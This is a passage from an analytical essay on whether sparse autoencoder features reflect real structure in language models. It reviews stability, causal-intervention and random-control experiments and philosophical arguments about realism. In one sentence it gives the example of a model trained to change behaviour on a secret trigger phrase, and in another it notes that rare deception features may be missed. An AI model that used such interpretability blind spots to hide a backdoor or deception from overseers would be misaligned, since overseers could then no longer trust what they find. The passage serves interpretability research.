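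The low figure for the 20 features is surprising. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so if each run had placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, nearly every latent would have matched one in another run by chance. The autoencoders probably gave the plane fewer latents or mixed it with other directions. The experiment shows that features in a shared plane can be hard to recover, but free rotation within the plane may not be the cause. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

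The test is just as lenient in the weekday example. If two runs each have seven evenly spaced latents on the circle, each latent is at most 25.7 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so their cosine is at least 0.90. With four evenly spaced latents, the angle is at most 45 degrees, which still passes the 0.7 threshold. A match at this threshold therefore doesn't show whether a direction is fixed or arbitrary within a plane. Some of the 70 per cent of latents that persist in the embedding models could belong to continuous features. Conversely, if free rotation explains the unstable latents in GPT-2, the subspaces probably have more than two dimensions.

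### What would separate the two accounts?

One could train many autoencoders on the same model, select latents that span the same small subspace in every run, and pool their directions. If the atomic account is right, the directions should cluster tightly around a limited number of points, even if each run finds only some of them. If the model uses the whole subspace continuously, the directions should spread across it. Measuring the angles between directions would be more informative than counting matches above a threshold.

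Paulo and Belrose's nine runs are a rough version of this test. If the list of features were finite, we would expect the proportion of latents without a counterpart to fall towards zero with more runs. Instead it levelled off, which fits a continuous spread somewhat better. But nine runs may be too few to find rare features twice.

The accounts also differ on what should happen when the dictionary grows. If unstable latents are a varying selection from a finite list, they should become stable once the dictionary has room for the whole list. If they are arbitrary directions in a subspace, extra room shouldn't make them stable. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents in nine layers from GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The unstable proportion fell in four layers, including from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2, and rose in five, including from 6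 to 47 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia. The number of stable latents more than doubled in every layer, which fits the atomic theory's growing list, but the results for the unstable ones support neither account. Even the largest of these dictionaries may be too small for the whole list, and the right value of *k* is unknown.

Each account may also be right about some of a model's features. A model could represent Arabic script by a single direction and the time of the week by a plane. Its basic parts would then include subspaces of different sizes. An autoencoder that describes everything with single directions could return a different list each time, even though the parts were fixed.

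## Does the model use the extracted features, or do the method and the data supply them?

A sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, which depend on the text as well as on the model. Arabic text looks different from English text before any model processes it, so an autoencoder could learn a latent for Arabic script even if the model never used the distinction. The autoencoder's training could also impose structure that the model lacks, because it rewards sparse descriptions whether or not the model computes with sparse features. Researchers have tested for both problems by changing latents to see how the model's output changes, and by repeating their analyses with random weights in the model or the autoencoder.

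### Removing and amplifying a latent

Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script latent from their one-layer model by subtracting its contribution from the activation at the layer they were studying, then running the rest of the model. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens became worse, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts also use. The researchers then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing the list.

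These effects are independent evidence because the autoencoder's training didn't use the model's outputs. If the latent reflected only a regularity in the text, we would have no particular reason to expect its direction to make Arabic tokens more likely.

The researchers also checked a broader sample of latents. They gave Claude a description of the texts that activate a latent or a neuron and asked whether that latent or neuron would make a particular token more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. So a typical latent's effects fit its description better than a neuron's do, though far from perfectly.

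Such tests show that the model uses information along a direction, but not that the direction is one of its basic parts. In the earlier network with separate features for colours and shapes, adding a compound "blue square" direction would make later layers treat the object as both blue and square. The compound direction would pass the test even though the network has no "blue square" feature.

A one-layer model is also the easiest case, because a latent affects the output almost directly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) includes a causal test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The aim is to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Parisians. A trained mask selects which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score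 averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving the others alone.

Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 in a middle layer of Gemma, a moderate success. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first task and succeed at the second. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, the scores were only 0.51 to 0.53, so there is little sign that the edits worked there.

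### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If the text supplies the latents, an autoencoder should also find interpretable ones in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each of their model's weight matrices. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model's activations found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop, but they couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

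Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They scored automatic explanations of the latents, much as Paulo and Belrose did. In the smaller models, explanations scored higher for the trained networks than for the random ones, but in the largest the scores were similar.

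The random networks still received real text, and each token had the same starting vector wherever it appeared. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the explanations of the latents did little better than chance. This suggests that the latents in the random networks came from regularities in the input.

A short calculation shows how a random layer can preserve such regularities. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and the columns of *D* are their directions. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the output is

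*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an autoencoder can find the same features in the output even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks could make the activations look even sparser.

The latents of trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks and was generally lower in the random ones. The score for explanations doesn't reflect this difference, because a latent that responds to only one token can still have an accurate explanation,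 such as "responds to the word *file*".

Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They point out that preserving the structure of the input is a simple computation, which the autoencoder may describe correctly. Their result undermines the inference from "the latents have good explanations" to "the model learned these features", but not the removal and amplification tests, because a random network makes no useful predictions for a latent to support.

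### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the models as they were and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- In the first, the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder can learn when to activate each latent.
- In the second, the encoder weights are random and never change, but the decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.
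- In the third, the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The best restricted autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on three common tests: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. Probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. The researchers concluded that these scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

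These comparisons use whichever restricted autoencoder did best on each test. The table shows the separate results for a middle layer of Gemma, with 160 latents active for each token on average.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

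The autoencoder with a random decoder did well on probing but had little success at editing. The one that matched ordinary autoencoders at editing did worse on probing, and it was also the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point **r** has the form

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

where **u** can be any direction at right angles to **r**. Training can therefore choose more than a third of the direction's squared length (0.6² = 0.36). If **u** points towards a feature of the model, the latent's direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn which inputs activate the latent, so good explanations are less surprising than the word "random" suggests.

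Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a restricted direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. The calculation holds for the starting directions, but a latent can be useful without aligning that closely with a feature. Their stricter versions raise more doubt about ordinary autoencoders, because even when each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its starting direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

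The design of the tests also raises the scores of random dictionaries. For each concept, probing picks the best of 73,728 latents, and some of these will match the concept by chance. The editing test trains its mask to produce the right changes, so it can combine many latents that mean little individually. Holding a single Arabic latent at a high value is a harder test in this respect, because nobody selects a combination of latents to produce Arabic text.

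Ordinary autoencoders still have an advantage over restricted versions. Across two models, three layers and two designs, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Many of the remaining differences may also be real, since three seeds per comparison could be too few to detect them.

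A defender of autoencoders could reply that latents represent features in groups rather than one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by repeating the probing test with the best five latents for each concept. Ordinary autoencoders beat the best restricted ones by only 3 to 8 per cent, which the researchers took as evidence against the reply. But the gap looks larger when measured in errors. For one design, in a later layer of Gemma, the ordinary autoencoder's accuracy was 0.90 and the restricted one's was 0.83, so the restricted one made about 70 per cent more mistakes. This somewhat supports the reply, but if latents do represent features in groups, the case for interpreting them individually is weaker.

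The researchers describe their paper as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of autoencoders. The controls show that a score such as 0.90 means little unless we know what a restricted autoencoder would score on the same test. They don't show that the models lack features, or even that ordinary autoencoders fail to find them.

### Can autoencoders recover features that researchers put in?

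Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that learns broad and narrow latents together) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Since TopK found the correct solution, the failure of the other three is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

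In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as one might expect in real text. The four autoencoders each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

The lower figures are less of a problem if the goal is to describe a typical activation. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all the times any feature is active. The autoencoders found many of these common features, much as we would expect from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle. But a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception, would probably miss it.

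The artificial test may also be harder than the real problem, because interference was probably stronger in the artificial data. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma autoencoders used one active latent for every 14. But the artificial features were independent, whereas real ones are often related, so Korznikov and colleagues also used a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true directions. The other designs explained 77 to 89 per cent of the variance, but their average best cosines with the true directions were only 0.31 to 0.50.

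TopK's success doesn't show that it finds the true features of language models. On Gemma, restricted versions of TopK did about as well against ordinary TopK as restricted versions of the other designs did against their ordinary versions. The other methods' failures don't show that Gemma has no true features either, because those methods also failed on data that certainly had them.

### How much do the latents leave out?

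If a model is composed of features, a complete dictionary should account for everything important in its activations. The ordinary autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma and Llama explained between 80.5 and 88.7 per cent of the variance. The unexplained variance could matter more or less than its size suggests, because later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others.

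Researchers therefore also replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. One common measure is

share of loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

where *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*ᵣ is its loss with the reconstructions, and *L*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. For the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79 per cent. A dictionary 32 times larger recovered 94.5 per cent, which reduced the shortfall by about three quarters. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further improvement requires many more latents.

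In a deeper model, a dictionary can recover a high percentage of the loss and still make predictions substantially worse. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.5 and replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises it to 12.5. A dictionary that recovers 99 per cent of that 10-point increase would still leave the loss 0.1 above normal. Kim and colleagues reported increases of about this size for dedicated dictionaries. These increases typically lower the probability of the correct next token by 6 to 12 per cent.

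These measures also count latents that nobody understands. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test, in which a language model would predict each latent's activity from its explanation and researchers would run the original model on those predictions. They estimated that testing 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

The unexplained remainder doesn't refute the idea that models are made of features, because it may consist of rare features, features with several dimensions, or errors in the strengths of features already in the dictionary. But even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't capture the kind of tacit knowledge Smith describes.

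### Could a flexible enough mapping find any algorithm?

Tests of causal effects face a more general objection. To claim that a network computes with certain variables, researchers need a mapping from its activations to those variables, such as the one a sparse autoencoder provides. If the mapping can be complicated enough, it may do the computation itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied this problem in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the answer is the other person. The test works as follows:

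1. Run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person named is the giver.
2. Use the mapping to convert both activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second sentence to the first.
4. Convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish.

If the network uses this variable, its answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". Researchers train the mapping so that as many of these swaps as possible succeed.

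Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect mapping exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. Two of the assumptions explain why. First, every input must produce a different activation, so the mapping can identify the input from the activation. Second, every possible answer must have some activation that produces it, so the mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and select a matching activation. In effect, the mapping contains the algorithm and uses the network only to identify the input and produce the answer.

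The researchers also trained such mappings. With a sufficiently complex non-linear mapping, the swaps succeeded essentially every time in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A successful swap is therefore poor evidence about a network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the reason that later parts of a network can easily read information that a linear function can decode. It also notes that some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear mappings are already too permissive, while some small networks seem to represent variables non-linearly. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings worked well only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results intuitively more convincing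 but couldn't justify that preference formally.

Another option is to weigh a mapping's success against its complexity. Researchers who train classifiers on activations have tried several ways of doing this without settling on one. A third option is to require that the mapping work on new cases, since one that has only memorised its examples should fail. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. But this requirement isn't a complete safeguard, because the learned mappings did work on new sentences when the names were familiar.

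Even a linear mapping can make a model seem to use a feature that it ignores. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the added neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A linear mapping could choose a coordinate halfway between the two directions. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman to one about a man would add 3 to both values. The verb direction would move from −1 to 2, and the model would write "are" instead of "is", so gender would seem to control the verb.

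The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature and report finding examples with linear mappings in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a model.

Sparse autoencoders are less exposed to this problem because their training doesn't reward any effect on the model's output. It therefore doesn't push them to join a direction that detects gender to one that changes verbs, unless the two already tend to occur together in the activations. This makes the Arabic-script result stronger evidence than a successful swap using a mapping trained to produce that swap. The editing test on Gemma falls between the two because its mask was trained for its effect on the output, but its latents were not.

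## If features recur across models, does it follow that they are real?

In a note, Bricken and colleagues gave three reasons why recurrence might suggest that features are "real", and each supports a different conclusion.

Their first reason is that recurring latents are probably not just artefacts of dictionary learning, or that if they are, the artefacts arise consistently. This qualification weakens the argument, because comparing two runs can rule out an accident of one run but not an error that the method makes every time. A scratched camera lens, for example, puts the same line across photographs of two different landscapes.

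The second reason is that, wherever the latents come from, researchers can treat them as "replicable, reliable, recurring units of analysis". This supports the practical conclusion that what someone learns from one model will probably apply to others, which could be true even if features weren't parts of any model. Similarly, people all over the northern hemisphere recognise the constellation Cassiopeia and can use it to find north, even though its stars lie at very different distances and only look like a group from our direction.

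The third reason is that recurrence is surprising, and is what we would expect if models were "literally representing some finite, discrete set of features" in superposition. Only this reason bears directly on whether models are composed of features. We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Latents extracted from separately trained models match.
2. They would be unlikely to match unless the models themselves represented the same features.
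3. The models therefore probably represent the same features.
4. A feature that separate models represent has some existence beyond any one of them.

It is partly true that features recur across models. Latents match better than neurons between models with different seeds, and they match almost as well between a transformer and Mamba, but large dictionaries also contain many latents without a close counterpart. The inference that recurring features are therefore real is more doubtful.

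### Could something else explain the match?

Separately trained models can have the same features because of something else they share, such as training data, architecture or the method used to extract the features. Two clocks usually show the same time for a similar reason, since people set both by the same standard. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their two models shared their data and architecture, and called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

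Two sparse autoencoders may learn similar dictionaries of features because the researchers made the same assumptions both times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparsely active and linearly represented. Anyone who chooses the TopK or JumpReLU design also assumes that a feature's activity isn't usually both small and important.

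To exclude this cause, researchers need to find the same feature by a method that doesn't share those assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Realism* gives an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Small dense bodies in blood platelets are visible under both light and electron microscopes. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so they are unlikely to produce the same artefact.

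Interpretability researchers have a few similar cases. Bricken and colleagues found latents for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capital letters. Their group had earlier found single neurons for all three, without an autoencoder, in one-layer models that used a different activation function, SoLU. The two methods aren't fully independent, because researchers designed SoLU to make neurons more monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues also found latents for regions such as Australia and Canada that resemble neurons in models of images and text, but they found none that clearly resembled those models' emotion neurons. These comparisons are informal, and with up to 131,072 latents in a dictionary, it is fairly easy to find one that resembles something in the literature.

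Comparing models with different architectures tests whether latents match because of a shared architecture. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, the average correlation hardly fell, so a shared architecture can't be the main reason latents match. But both models learned to predict the next token, and this shared training objective could also make their latents match.

Shared data could produce matching latents in two ways. The models may have learned the same regularities from the data, or their activations may carry regularities that the models never learned. Only the second possibility threatens the conclusion that the models represent the same features. Even a random layer can preserve the sparse structure of its input, so autoencoders could find matching latents in networks that have learned nothing. Researchers can check for this by matching dictionaries from two untrained networks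 given the same text. If the median correlation between them were 0.6, for example, the 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found for trained models would be much weaker evidence that those models represent the same features.

Another control is to train the models on different data, which shows how much a feature depends on a particular dataset. Both one-layer models learned a feature for the journal abbreviation "pone" because their training text contains an unusual amount of science. Bricken and colleagues estimate that abbreviations for this publisher's journals make up at least one token in 10,000. Such a feature would not help a model trained only on novels.

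### Is structure in the data real enough?

A realist about features can accept that the data are the common cause of the recurrence. Bricken and colleagues argue similarly that a feature that helps one model represent the data will probably help another, and that a good dictionary-learning algorithm should find it in both. If two surveyors map the same coast, their maps will be similar because the coast is their common cause, and the coast is also what both maps represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that training data inherit their structure from the world, and that models generalise to the extent that they learn this structure.

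This is a good defence of the fourth step, but it makes the conclusion less interesting. Arabic script existed long before language models, and nobody doubts that it is real. If a feature has "existence beyond individual models" only in the sense that texts contain the regularity, its existence doesn't settle whether a model is composed of features.

The earlier distinction between content and vehicle explains the gap. Recurrence is evidence that models share a content, such as Arabic script, but the vehicle might be a single direction in one model and a larger subspace in another. Similarly, two surveyors can record the same coast, one as a drawing and the other as a list of coordinates. To learn which vehicle a model uses, we have to examine that model's representation directly.

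### How much should recurrence change our minds?

Bayes' theorem shows why the controls matter so much. Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose we think there is an even chance that certain features are real, in the sense that the models themselves represent them. We then learn that the features recur. The theorem tells us to update as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(recurrence if real) / *P*(recurrence if not real)

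Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that the features are real, and that real features would recur 90 per cent of the time. If the shared data and method would produce recurrence 80 per cent of the time even if the features were not real, seeing them recur multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raises the probability to only about 53 per cent. If controls cut the 80 per cent to 20, recurrence multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability to about 82 per cent.

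| Recurrence if real | Recurrence if not real | Probability of "real" if they recur | Probability of "real" if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

In the top row, failing the test would have changed our minds much more than passing it. Comparing very similar models is therefore useful mainly for trying to refute realism.

The bottom row allows for the possibility that strict controls, which make artefacts less likely to recur, also make real features less likely to recur. Models trained on very different texts may have different features, all of them real.

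Repeating an uncontrolled comparison doesn't help much, because when the pairs of models share their data and extraction method, whatever explains the first match probably explains the rest. Ten results like the one in the top row would together raise the probability to about 76 per cent if they were independent.

The strength of the evidence from a match also depends on the latent. A match between latents for a letter or a punctuation mark is weak evidence, because we would expect almost any network that reads the text to have them. A close match between latents for a more complex property would be stronger evidence.

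### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case for realism about features on success rather than recurrence. They adapt the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they describe exist. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". For example, theories about electrons make very accurate predictions, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing like electrons existed.

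They apply the argument twice, first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of networks.

1. A trained network works rather like a scientific theory, because it summarises past data and predicts new data. Its success would be a miracle if its representations and computations didn't roughly correspond to things and laws in the world.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation of the network correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and that interventions confirm what those activations represent. This would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match what the network does.

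Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation". They add that the argument could explain the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks that predict better should converge on the true structure of whatever produced their data.

Their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because they leave open how a network represents its variables. The test for researchers' explanations is also hard to pass. One explanation they count as a success describes how small networks add numbers on a clock. They acknowledge that some others noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation, as current dictionaries for language models also do.

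Bas van Fraassen objected to the no-miracles argument by comparing theories to organisms. He argued that only successful theories survive, so we shouldn't be surprised that the ones we have are successful. The comparison seems even more apt for networks, because training keeps adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can still ask why a particular theory succeeds. Training explains how a network came to have good weights, but we still need to explain why those weights make the network accurate on new text.

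The base-rate objection is more serious. Suppose a test for a disease never misses a case but gives a false positive for one healthy person in ten. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 1,000 people will produce about one true positive and 100 false ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Likewise, even if false theories rarely succeed, most successful theories could be false if true ones are rare enough. The invented example above avoided this problem by assuming even odds. If we had started at 10 per cent, recurrence under good controls would have raised the probability only to 33 per cent.

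Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use this objection to explain why the debate about realism seems impossible to settle. They also consider it as an objection to the main argument against realism, the pessimistic induction. *Arguments for and against scientific realism* presents that argument by describing the history of science as a "graveyard" of theories that were once successful.

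*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) gives one realist reply, that the argument concerns only well-established theories, not current theories in general. A similar restriction on features might admit only latents that recur, pass causal tests and survive changes in the extraction method. This would make the argument more convincing, but it would then cover only some of the latents in a dictionary.

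Another reply is to estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the argument, which does this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that true theories succeed 90 per cent of the time and false ones 10 per cent. If half of a field's theories succeed, then half of its theories must be true, as are 90 per cent of the successful ones. If 12 per cent succeed, then 2.5 per cent of the field's theories are true, and only about 19 per cent of the successful ones are.

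Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can build artificial data with known features and count how often a successful dictionary recovers those features. In experiments so far, some autoencoders reconstructed such data fairly well but recovered almost none of the true features, so a dictionary can be moderately successful without being right. However, these experiments mainly test reconstruction, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require success under intervention.

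*The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) shows that the strength of the no miracles argument depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are. By this standard, the argument is fairly weak for whole dictionaries of features, which change with the seed, the size and the rule that enforces sparsity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that there is only one correct idealised explanation of a network. This doesn't follow from an explanation's success, because explanations at different levels can both succeed. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if we assume that a single correct decomposition exists.

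*Explaining AI's successes* (April 2026) makes a more modest version of the argument. It concludes only that successful AI systems contain "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were about something. Its authors had previously argued for full representations, and they consider the new version more plausible because it claims less. They use it to discuss the predictions of GraphCast, an AI weather forecasting system. The argument is meant to be acceptable even to people who reject scientific realism, but it leaves open what, if anything, the internal states are about.

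### Do matching states represent the same thing?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that we can't infer what models represent from convergence between them. The paper criticizes the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but its argument also applies to individual features.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described a puzzle he called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the person sometimes mistakes a horse for one. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person is never wrong. Correlation alone can't solve the problem, because the state correlates even better with the disjunction than with dogs.

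The same problem arises for latents. One model might have a latent for Arabic script and another a latent for the Arabic language. If nearly all the text in Arabic script is in Arabic, the two latents will be active on the same tokens and have a correlation close to 1. Persian text would distinguish them, because Persian uses a form of the same script. Researchers can test for alternatives like this one, but whatever finite collection of texts they use, other alternatives will still fit it.

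Many philosophers answer that what a state represents depends on its function. In Ruth Millikan's theory, this function comes from evolution, which would seem to exclude language models. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises a similar difficulty. He is an exact copy of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, so his brain states have no evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea's theory also allows functions to come from learning, so Swampman's states could come to represent things once he had interacted with the world and learned from the results. Landau and Keren think a trained network's states could come to represent things in much the same way.

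If function determines content, researchers need to know how later parts of the network use a state as well as what activates it. Landau and Keren therefore see a role for mechanistic interpretability. But interventions need care. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's argument that one method of removing information from activations can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that accompanies it.

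Williams and colleagues also mention theories on which internal states get their content from being arranged in the same way as the things they represent. If one of these theories is right, similar arrangements in two models are directly relevant to content. But an arrangement can fit more than one subject. The earlier square of red and blue eggs and cubes could equally well represent hot and cold cups and plates, and we couldn't tell which from its shape.

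Landau and Keren conclude that, without an account of content, the evidence for convergence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This objection weakens the case for universality more than the case for the reality of features within one model. A variable can be part of a computation even if we have described it wrongly. But to claim that two models have the *same* feature, we need a reason to think that their states have the same content.

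### Real in one model, or present in all and used by none

A feature can be real in a model without being universal. Networks trained on S₅ with different seeds learned different mathematical representations, yet each network's answers depended on those it had learned. A developer could also train a single model to change its behaviour whenever it reads a secret phrase. The state that detects the phrase would control this change even if no other model had anything like it. Researchers who kept only the latents that recur across models would discard the latent for that state.

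A feature can recur across models without the models using it. Every heart makes a thumping sound, which doctors use to diagnose disease, but the sound does nothing to pump blood. Similarly, networks with random weights all preserve information about which token they have just read. Researchers can detect this information, but the networks don't use it to do anything useful.

To find out whether activations represent a property in a particular model, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from Harding:

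- **Information:** researchers can read the property from the activations.
- **Use:** removing this information makes the model worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** adding the information to the activations for an input without the property makes the model more likely to treat the input as having it.

The Arabic-script latent in the one-layer model does well on all three tests, none of which requires a second model. Some philosophers, known as entity realists, take a similar view of unobservable things in general. They hold that we have good reason to believe in one once we know enough about its causes and effects to use it to change something else. But a compound direction such as "blue square" could also pass the three tests.

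Recurrence would be better evidence if researchers combined it with tests of new predictions, which many realists weigh most heavily when judging a theory. A researcher could study a latent in one model, use it to predict what the matching latent does in another, and then intervene on the second model to check. The prediction could fail even if the two latents had similar activity on the same text. Ognev and colleagues came close to this test when they amplified matching latents in four language models, and the effects agreed only partly.
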